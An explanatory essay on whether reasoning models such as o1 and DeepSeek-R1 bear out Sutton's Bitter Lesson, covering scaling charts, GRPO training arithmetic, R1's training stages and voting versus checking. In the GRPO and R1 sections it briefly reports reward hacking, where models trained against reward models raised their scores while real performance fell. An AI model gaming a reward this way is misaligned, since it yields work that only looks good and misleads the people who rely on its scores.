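# Do reasoning models support Sutton's claim that search and learning scale with computation?

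## Sutton's claim about search and learning, and the argument from reasoning models

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that in artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a task. He named two such general methods, search and learning. Search uses computation to generate and compare many possibilities before choosing one, as a chess program does when it examines many continuations before moving. Learning uses computation to change a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, based on data or the system's own experience. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

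Reasoning models, a kind of language model developed from 2024 on, write out long working before they answer. They do better when developers use more computation to train them, and when they have longer to work on a problem. Some researchers took this as further confirmation of Sutton's claim about search and learning, now in language. Others object that the models rely on an enormous stock of human writing and a good deal of engineering. Judging between these views depends on exactly what Sutton claimed, which readers have often overstated.

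### What Sutton argued in 2019

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. During a project of a few years, a researcher has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so building in domain knowledge is almost the only way to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Methods that can use the extra computation to produce better results benefit from this, unlike hand-written rules.

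Sutton supports the point with four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 through massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture what strong players understand. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game, but that effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning also mattered in Go, where programs played against themselves to learn a value function, an estimate of how good a position is.

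In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition contest. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer a hidden sequence (the words) from an observed one (the sound). The statistical methods did much more computation, and they won. Deep learning later used even more computation and relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes. These networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, and certain invariances.

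Sutton draws four observations from this history. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off and the approach even holds back further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation through search and learning.

The winning systems relied on human knowledge more than this summary suggests. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who published notes on the essay, points out that Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second but judged them by roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of these features, which concerned how to value a rook on the same file as a pawn that could capture, was critically important in the second game of the 1997 match. In Sutton's own account of vision, convolution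 remains as something people built in. The winning systems still used more computation and less human knowledge than their rivals did, and it would be unfair to hold reasoning models to a stricter standard than Deep Blue.

### Three claims, and what they leave open

The essay contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for the others:

- (a) Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.
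- (b) They overtake systems into which researchers have built human knowledge.
- (c) Researchers should build in only methods of discovery, and leave the discoveries to the system.

Claim (a) concerns how performance changes as computation increases. Sutton writes that search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily", which is hedged and doesn't specify a rate of improvement. A method that gained one point for every thousandfold increase in computation would satisfy the claim.

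Claim (b) compares methods, so testing it requires a rival, and the rate of improvement matters a great deal. The time limit matters too, and Nielsen complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that the approach of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess from the rules alone, would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Without a time limit, a defender of (b) can dismiss every victory of a hand-built system as a short-term effect.

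Claim (c) is advice based on (b) and on the further view that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. A person could accept (a) and (b) but still decline the advice if a mixture of built-in knowledge and computation does best over the ten years their system has to work. Sutton grants that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, people grow attached to one of them, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

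Sutton also thinks algorithms matter. He writes that computation won in speech recognition once it had become plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". Hidden Markov models were such a means, as self-play was in Go, and people had to invent both. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, and the "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Sutton's text supports only the soft reading. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that tuning by researchers does work but scales much worse than computation, Sutton agreed. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not hold for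 the next seventy. A new case that fits the lesson therefore adds to the evidence but cannot establish a law, and one failure would not overturn the record.

### From a language model to a reasoning model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. The resulting model is called the base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, but it has not yet been trained to solve problems correctly.

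A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The model produces each token from the tokens before it, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Reinforcement learning makes this intermediate text more useful. The model writes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and successful attempts earn a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in rewarded attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely in this way, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

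Besides pretraining, developers can now put more computation into reinforcement learning and into inference, which is running the trained model. Inference compute grows with each token the model generates, so a longer chain of thought uses more of it. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes scaling reinforcement learning as training the AI in more effective reasoning techniques, and scaling inference as allowing it to think for longer.

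OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

The announcement also contained the chart from which most of the later argument descends. It has two panels. Both show o1's accuracy on the AIME rising along a nearly straight line, in one panel with the computation spent on training and in the other with the computation spent on answering. The horizontal axis of each is logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line on such a chart has the form

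$$A = a + b \log_{10} C,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is computation, and $b$ is the number of points gained each time computation grows tenfold. With $b = 10$, a model at 40% needs ten times the computation to reach 50% and a thousand times to reach 70%. The line looks like steady progress, and the bill for each further step is ten times the last one.

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord cautions against reading too much into such a line. He compares o1's chart with results from plain repetition, in which researchers ran a language model up to thousands of times on a problem and kept the best solution. Those results also look fairly straight on a logarithmic axis between about 20% and 80%, though they bend at the ends because no score can pass 100%. OpenAI put no numbers on its compute axis, so the chart can't be used to measure how far o1 improves on repetition.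 Ord guesses that it does improve, but finds little in the published data to show it. He thinks a steeper line or a higher plateau would be more informative than a curve shifted to the left, which only reduces the computation needed by a constant factor. His example of a steeper line comes from game-playing programs, where alpha-beta pruning, a way of skipping moves that cannot affect the result, halves the exponent in the amount of computation search requires.

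### The argument

Jesse Hoogland's *o1: a technical primer* makes the argument most directly. After a decade of ever larger pretraining, Hoogland writes, it is easy to forget that the bitter lesson concerns search as well as learning. He argues that o1 adds search, because although it uses no explicit search algorithm, reinforcement learning has made it better at an implicit search in its chain of thought. People who build reasoning models argue along similar lines. Noam Brown's slides for a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs* (2026), go from his own poker programs to o1 and its successors at OpenAI, and end with Sutton's sentence about search and learning. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning from its base model, and titled the section on its behaviour "A Bitter Lesson". Sutton has been more reserved. At MIT in May 2026,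 he left open whether another approach will supersede language models, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. Reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning compute and with more thinking time.
2. These are learning and search in Sutton's sense.
3. The gains come from compute and not from cleverness specific to the moment.
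4. Developers build in little human knowledge.

Conclusion: reasoning models support claims (a) to (c).

Claim (a) rests on premises 1 to 3, which would show that search and learning, and not something else, keep improving performance as compute grows. Claims (b) and (c) also require premise 4. Claim (b) further requires a comparison with a system that has more human knowledge built in, which none of the premises provides. Comparisons of this kind exist for programming competitions.

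### What would count for and against each premise

Claim (a), that the models improve with compute, is the easiest of the four to test. The best support would be a curve for one model and one method that keeps rising as compute is multiplied many times, with real numbers on the compute axis and problems the developer did not pick. A plateau well short of a perfect score would count against the claim, as would a slope so shallow that nobody could afford the next increase in compute, though this hurts (b) more than (a). A plateau at 100% would show only that the test can't measure further improvement. Some ways of using inference compute do stall early. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen, and according to Brown the gains from this flatten before 100 samples. Chains of thought have gone further. Brown puts o1's working time at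 seconds, that of its successor o3 at minutes, and that of OpenAI's mathematical olympiad model at hours, while programs that manage a model over many steps now run for days or weeks. These times show that developers can make models think for much longer, but not how much each further hour improves the results.

The learning half of premise 2 needs little defence, since reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters in light of its own attempts. The search half is harder to establish. A chain of thought is a single string of tokens, and it amounts to search only if the model uses it to produce alternatives and choose between them. Evidence for search would be chains that try an approach, drop it and take up another, with accuracy shown to depend on these changes. Extra text that compares nothing would be evidence against it, and there is some. When Tang and colleagues doubled the maximum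 response length for a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, its answers grew nearly twice as long but its reward barely moved. They also found that answers kept getting longer on easy questions the model already solved at the first try. However, Sutton told Patel that mathematics is closer to "standard planning", the working out of consequences from given assumptions, than to learning about the physical world. Mathematics is therefore a favourable place to look for search, but perhaps an unrepresentative one.

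Premise 3 depends on the training recipe, the set of choices that turns compute into a trained model, such as the loss function, the numerical precision and the rule for rewards. If two teams spend the same compute on different recipes and get very different results, part of what looks like a return on compute is a return on ideas. The premise survives if the gap closes as compute grows. Tang and colleagues report a hard case. In their tests on the smaller model, a standard version of the training collapsed within about 800 steps, because the software that generated the attempts and the software that updated the parameters computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. A small change to one formula kept the run stable. Sutton's "means" leaves room for a repair like this, provided it still works at the next scale up. The evidence would count against the premise if every increase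 in scale required a new invention, or if the inventions accounted for most of the improvement.

The programming contests bear on both premise 4 and claim (b). OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two systems on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students with six problems and 600 points. The first, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with further training on code and a hand-designed procedure for selecting which programs to submit. It split each problem into its subtasks, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, grouped the candidates by their outputs on 256 test inputs, and ranked the groups by a score whose weights the team had tuned on earlier olympiads. With the 50 submissions that the rules allow, it scored 213 points. Fifty random picks from the same candidates would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure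 added almost 60 points.

The second system, o3, was trained with more reinforcement learning and used no such procedure. The team drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. On the contest site CodeForces, an early version of o3 was rated 2724, against 2214 for o1-ioi with its full procedure. o3 also learned to check its work in a way that resembled part of o1-ioi's procedure. It would write a slow but simple program for a problem and compare that program's outputs with those of the fast one.

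This is close to the pattern of Sutton's four cases, and it is the kind of evidence premise 4 needs. However, OpenAI compared a stronger model without the procedure to a weaker one with it, so the result does not show how much the procedure would have added to o3. Hand-built parts also remain in use. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system for the same olympiad that combines large-scale curation of problems, synthetic training data and a purpose-made routine for refining answers at test time. The specialised training of the larger of its two models used no reinforcement learning, only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Sutton would expect this in the short term, but a defender of (b) should still say when such systems ought to disappear.

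Scale can also make a built-in part unnecessary within a single project. Tang and colleagues needed a hand-designed reward to get their smaller model to structure its working and check its answers, but their trillion-parameter model learned to do both without one. They still imposed a strict format on the end of each answer, lengthened responses on a schedule, and sorted problems by difficulty. They also describe what the model learned in pretraining as a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

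That last point leads to a dispute about whose knowledge counts. Rogers observes that Sutton's essay concerns the domain knowledge that researchers build into their systems. A language model contains little of that knowledge but a vast amount of what other people have written. The result from o3 is strong evidence for premise 4 if only the researchers' knowledge counts. If the training text also counts, the model's use of it is evidence against the premise even before reinforcement learning begins, though evidence that the later training produces abilities the text did not supply could still support the premise.

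## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

Whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that human text did not supply depends on how it changes the model. Researchers call the kind that uses automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the version used by the Chinese company DeepSeek and presents two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while DeepSeek-R1 went through several further stages that made it suitable for ordinary users.

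### One training step

Both models learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced the year before. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem. It picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so the answers differ.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
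3. The training software compares each reward with the group's average. The difference, suitably scaled, is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in better-than-average answers become more likely and tokens in worse ones less likely.
5. The cycle starts again with new problems and the slightly changed model.

In each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a program could find it and compare it with the known answer. A matching answer received a reward of 1, and any other answer received 0. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept their reasoning between two fixed markers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the problem set because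 their correctness is hard to determine.

Reinforcement learning on language models had often used a reward model instead of an answer key. A reward model is a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning problems because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives an example in which, during training against a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on CodeForces problems fell. An answer key is harder to exploit, but far fewer tasks have one.

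The advantage of the $i$-th answer in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is that answer's reward and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The software has no idea which step of the working was the good one, and a blunder in an answer that came out right gets the same encouragement as everything around it. The method relies on averages. Over many thousands of answers, a useful step turns up more often in right answers than in wrong ones, so on balance its probability rises.

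Clipping limits how much the model changes in response to any one set of answers. DeepSeek's software collected 8,192 answers at a time, divided them into 16 batches and updated the parameters after each batch, so by the last batch the model differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. The software therefore computes the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. Many versions of GRPO do this token by token. If the limit is 20% either way and a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, the ratio is 1.25, which is past the limit. The token then adds no further upward push to its probability, even if the answer was right. Similarly, a token in a wrong answer adds no further downward push once its ratio has fallen below 0.8.

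DeepSeek set this limit very loosely in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, where the ratio could reach 11 before it was clipped. Guo and colleagues report that a tighter limit discarded the training signal from many tokens, while a looser one risked making training unstable. They also applied a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which they replaced with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later versions of the algorithm drop that penalty.

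GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict from a partly written answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. Accurate prediction is also nearly impossible when the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a model with 16 billion parameters, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual setting but almost as well after careful tuning, according to Guo and colleagues' supplement. GRPO's main contribution is therefore that training needs fewer computing resources and less tuning. In Sutton's terms, it is another way to use computation.

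### A worked example

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a problem and 4 of them are right. The rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s. Their mean is 4/16 = 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The four positive advantages and twelve negative ones sum to zero. If all 16 answers follow the format, the format reward doesn't change the advantages, because adding a point to every reward also raises the mean by one point.

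The size of the push depends on how rare success was:

| Right answers out of 16 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem is reinforced more than twice as strongly as each success in the first example. When the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, however, every reward equals the mean and the group yields no signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right answer and one wrong one. The formula also divides zero by zero in these cases, so *AgentMath* (2025), which uses GRPO to train a model that works with tools, adds a tiny constant to the denominator.

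The model must already solve a problem occasionally before it can learn from it. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1%, a group of 16 attempts contains no right answer 85% of the time. With 64 attempts, the figure falls to 53%. More computation therefore lets the model learn from harder problems, as long as its initial chance of solving them is above zero. Each training step also combines some search with learning, since the model generates many answers and the software compares them.

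### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied this procedure to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers would normally have fine-tuned such a model on worked solutions first, but Guo and colleagues skipped that step because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The prompt asked only for a reasoning process followed by an answer, with no advice on how to reason. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, according to Guo and colleagues' supplement.

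Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores about 38%. Most of the improvement came on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, the model soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

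*DeepSeek-R1*, the preprint DeepSeek released in January 2025, had given the final AIME score as 71.0%. The training details in the *Nature* version suggest a plausible but unconfirmed reason for the change. DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit, and both accuracy and answer length jumped. If the 71.0% dates from before the jump, the two figures are consistent. But both versions of the paper give the same scores for R1-Zero on a set of 500 MATH problems, on CodeForces and on LiveCodeBench, another programming test, and a model trained for longer would probably have scored differently on at least one of them.

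Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although no reward favoured length. This can happen if answers that recheck their working are right more often, because the training step then raises the probability of the tokens that begin a recheck, and the next round of answers contains more of them. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth to the model's own adaptation "rather than external modifications". That holds for most of the run, but the jump at step 8,200 followed a change that the team made by hand.

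How the model used the extra length is harder to measure. Three experts at DeepSeek listed words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and counted them during training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one much-quoted answer, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait", announced an "aha moment" and went back to the beginning. DeepSeek presents these changes as reasoning strategies that nobody taught the model. The counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an answer ten times as long has room for ten times as many of these words, and "wait" became much more common at about the time the length limit was doubled. The counts also don't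 show whether the model corrected any mistakes when it rechecked its work.

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning occupied 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $202,000, assuming $2 per chip-hour. R1 itself took another 41,000 chip-hours, and preparing its fine-tuning data took 5,000, bringing the total to $294,000. The research group Epoch AI had earlier relayed an estimate of around $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning. None of these figures includes pretraining, on which leading laboratories often spent tens of millions of dollars per model, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek's total also leaves out its trial runs on smaller models. The 62-point gain on AIME therefore cost little compared with pretraining. This is mixed evidence for Sutton's claim, because developers had a great deal of room to spend more on reinforcement learning,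 but nearly all of the computation behind R1-Zero had gone into predicting text that people wrote.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and did badly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix these faults, and Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage.

DeepSeek began by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. To make them, it kept R1-Zero's correct and legible answers, had human annotators rewrite some in a conversational first-person style, used a language model to convert more the same way, and had people check the results. According to the supplement, the motive was "primarily product-driven", and the vivid style of R1's reasoning is mostly a result of DeepSeek's engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another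 reason, which is that starting from examples avoids an unstable early phase of training.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward stopped the model from mixing languages, but in a test on a smaller model it slightly lowered the programming score.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate many more answers and kept the correct and readable ones, which yielded about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and software work, then went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the full set. This third stage was meant to provide breadth that mathematics and code could not. The last stage was more reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness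 and harmlessness. It ran for 1,700 steps but used the reward models only in the final 400, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad, CNMO 2024 (%) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science, GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
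| CodeForces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Following format instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| General requests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (% preferred) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The starter examples made the model much better at following instructions but much worse at mathematics. Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the small size of the starter set. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss on AIME. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions, but far higher on programming.

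In the preprint, DeepSeek attributed R1's advantage over R1-Zero to starter examples designed "with human priors". R1's lead on AIME was almost nine points when R1-Zero's score was given as 71.0%, but it is less than two with R1-Zero at 77.9%. R1-Zero, which had less human guidance in its later training, therefore reasons about as well as R1 in mathematics, as Sutton would have predicted. The human contribution shows mainly in whether people can read and use the result. The comparison is imperfect because R1 also had more training of other kinds.

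### Why earlier attempts gained little

Seven months before OpenAI announced o1, Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to mathematics. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%, and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%. These gains were useful, but the project gained at least as much from careful data selection. Shao and colleagues pretrained a base model on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and it beat Minerva, a model 77 times its size, on both tests. Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *T1* that, across the field, reinforcement learning had brought modest improvements in complex reasoning and had scaled less well than the earlier stages of training.

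DeepSeek used GRPO both times, so the algorithm can't explain the difference. The base model is a more likely explanation. Early in the development of R1, DeepSeek tried the training on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, though one with 32 billion reached only 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps, far below R1-Zero. Hou and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from their own recipe, which added 5 points on AIME to a model with 9 billion parameters, 20 to one with 14 billion and 26 to one with 32 billion. Empty groups are one likely reason, because a weak model seldom produces the right answer that the method needs. Factors other than size also matter, however. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics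 reached 22.3% on AIME after about 10,000 updates, against 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version of the same model.

Developers had also been starting reinforcement learning from models that imitated tidy solutions. A worked solution usually leaves out the wrong turns, so a model that copies such solutions gets little practice in noticing its own mistakes. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without the imitation stage. Hou and colleagues kept that stage but changed the examples. They had language models attempt a problem, criticise the attempts, and combine errors and corrections into a single chain of thought. R1-Zero learned to reason without such examples, so they can't be essential for a large enough model.

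Training also depends on how much the model explores. Hou and colleagues note that earlier projects commonly sampled 8 or fewer answers per problem. They sampled 64, and their 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on science questions, which hardly figured in the training, rose by more than 6 points, compared with about 3 when they sampled 4. They also loosened the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which would otherwise have limited progress in a long training run. In PPO that penalty builds up with each token, and Guo and colleagues' supplement suggests that it may have discouraged long answers. Not every such finding transfers. Hou and colleagues' training often collapsed unless they made the sampling more random than usual, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero at the usual setting.

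DeepSeek also tried tree search and rewards for individual steps of reasoning, and dropped both. Nobody has varied all these factors one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Several of them (larger base models, more samples, longer answers, longer runs) are ways of spending more computation. Others removed a restriction that people had imposed, such as the requirement to imitate tidy solutions. Both kinds of change fit Sutton's account. The strength of the base model fits it less well, because it also depended on people choosing good training text.

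### Code, tools and longer tasks

R1's publication spread the method quickly. One researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said it had been "quite influential". Mathematics and programming contests were the natural starting point because checking an answer takes very little work. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts these tasks with the older use of reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful and less toxic, which had to rely on subjective judgements of what people like to read.

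Ordinary software work is harder to reward. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in software projects, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 solved 42.0%. This improvement was much smaller than the one in mathematics. A system named SWE-RL avoids the slow evaluation. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), its reward compares the model's repair with the correct one on record, which is much quicker than running the software. A medium-sized model trained on this reward with GRPO reached 41.0% on the same test. However, a repair that works but looks different from the recorded one may earn less reward than it deserves.

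R1 could not use tools such as calculators or search engines, though Guo and colleagues expected this to be easy to fix. Adding tools has required only slight changes to the method. *AgentMath* compares whole trajectories within a group, each the full record of a tool-using model's work on a problem, and gives each trajectory one reward and one advantage. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) separates the model's decision to call a tool from the execution of the call, but still takes its rewards from a rule-based check and its advantages from the formula above. *Reasoning Curriculum* starts with reinforcement learning on mathematics to develop reasoning for other subjects, and rewards only correctness, on the grounds that a reward for format can hinder exploration. The formula that Shao and colleagues introduced for school and competition mathematics in early 2024 has needed little change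 since, which is some evidence that the method is general.

Longer tasks make reinforcement learning harder in two ways. A single reward covers a much longer stretch of work, so it gives less information about each decision. Each attempt also takes longer. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million answers, which was feasible because the model could write thousands of them at once and a program could mark them almost instantly. By contrast, Epoch AI gives the example of a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes. At five minutes each, a single arm would need about fifty years to make as many attempts as R1-Zero did.

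## Whether thinking longer is a form of search

During R1-Zero's training, a program could check each answer against a known result. After training, there is usually no known result to check against. The model writes one long chain of thought, may abandon an idea along the way, and gives an answer. People who cite reasoning models as support for Sutton's claim treat this process as search in his sense. Testing whether it is requires a definition of search strict enough to rule out some processes.

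### The parts of a search

A search has a set of candidates, a way to generate them, a way to evaluate them and a rule for choosing one. A chess program's candidates are moves. It generates continuations from the rules, evaluates the resulting positions, and plays the move with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest replies. Sutton doesn't define search, but his first example, Deep Blue, has all four parts. A search supports his thesis only weakly, though, if it works on only one kind of problem or soon stops improving as computation grows.

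Developers spend inference compute on language models in four main ways:

| Method | Candidates | Evaluation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Complete answers, written independently | None | The most common answer |
| Best of N | Complete answers, written independently | A checker, such as a set of tests or a learned scorer | The answer with the best score |
| Tree search | Partial answers | An estimate of how promising each one is | The best branch, after exploring several |
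| One long chain of thought | Ideas tried one after another in a single text | The model's own judgement | Whatever answer the model ends with |

### Voting and checking

Voting picks the most common answer without evaluating whether it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote of 100 attempts picks the right answer only about 11% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 almost never does, because a larger sample identifies the most common answer more reliably and that answer is wrong. If the right answer still came up 30% of the time but no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, a vote of either size would nearly always succeed.

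As samples are added, the voted score on a whole test therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting can still help a good deal at first. Brown cites Google's Minerva, whose score on the MATH problems rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with voting.

A perfect checker changes the arithmetic, because one right answer is then enough. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

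$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with a hundred, and nearly 100% with a thousand. Voting would fail on such a problem if any wrong answer were more common than 1%.

Real checkers make mistakes, and generating more samples doesn't fix this. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. If 1% of the model's answers are right, only about half of the accepted answers are right, however many the model generates. If 0.1% are right, the figure falls to 9%. With repeated sampling, the checker's accuracy therefore matters most on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

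OpenAI's published scores for o1 are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function picked the best of 1,000. The last result used both more samples and a different selection method, so the scores don't isolate the scorer's effect. But accuracy from voting usually levels off before 100 samples, so a vote among 1,000 would probably have stayed near 83%.

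OpenAI's programming system, o1-ioi, provides a closer estimate of how many points an imperfect checker loses. At the 2024 olympiad, its hand-designed selection procedure raised its score from 156 points, the result of choosing submissions at random, to 213. When OpenAI relaxed the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, the system scored 362.14 without any selection procedure, just above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's own grader could identify the good programs. Many right answers were therefore already among the candidates, but the selection procedure recovered little more than a quarter of the 206 points between random choice and near-unlimited submission.

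A simple check can provide much of the benefit of selecting among programs. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-ioi had a CodeForces rating of 1807 without selection, 2092 after rejecting programs that failed the public tests, and 2214 with the full selection procedure. The public tests came with the problems, so about 70% of the improvement did not require a clever selection method.

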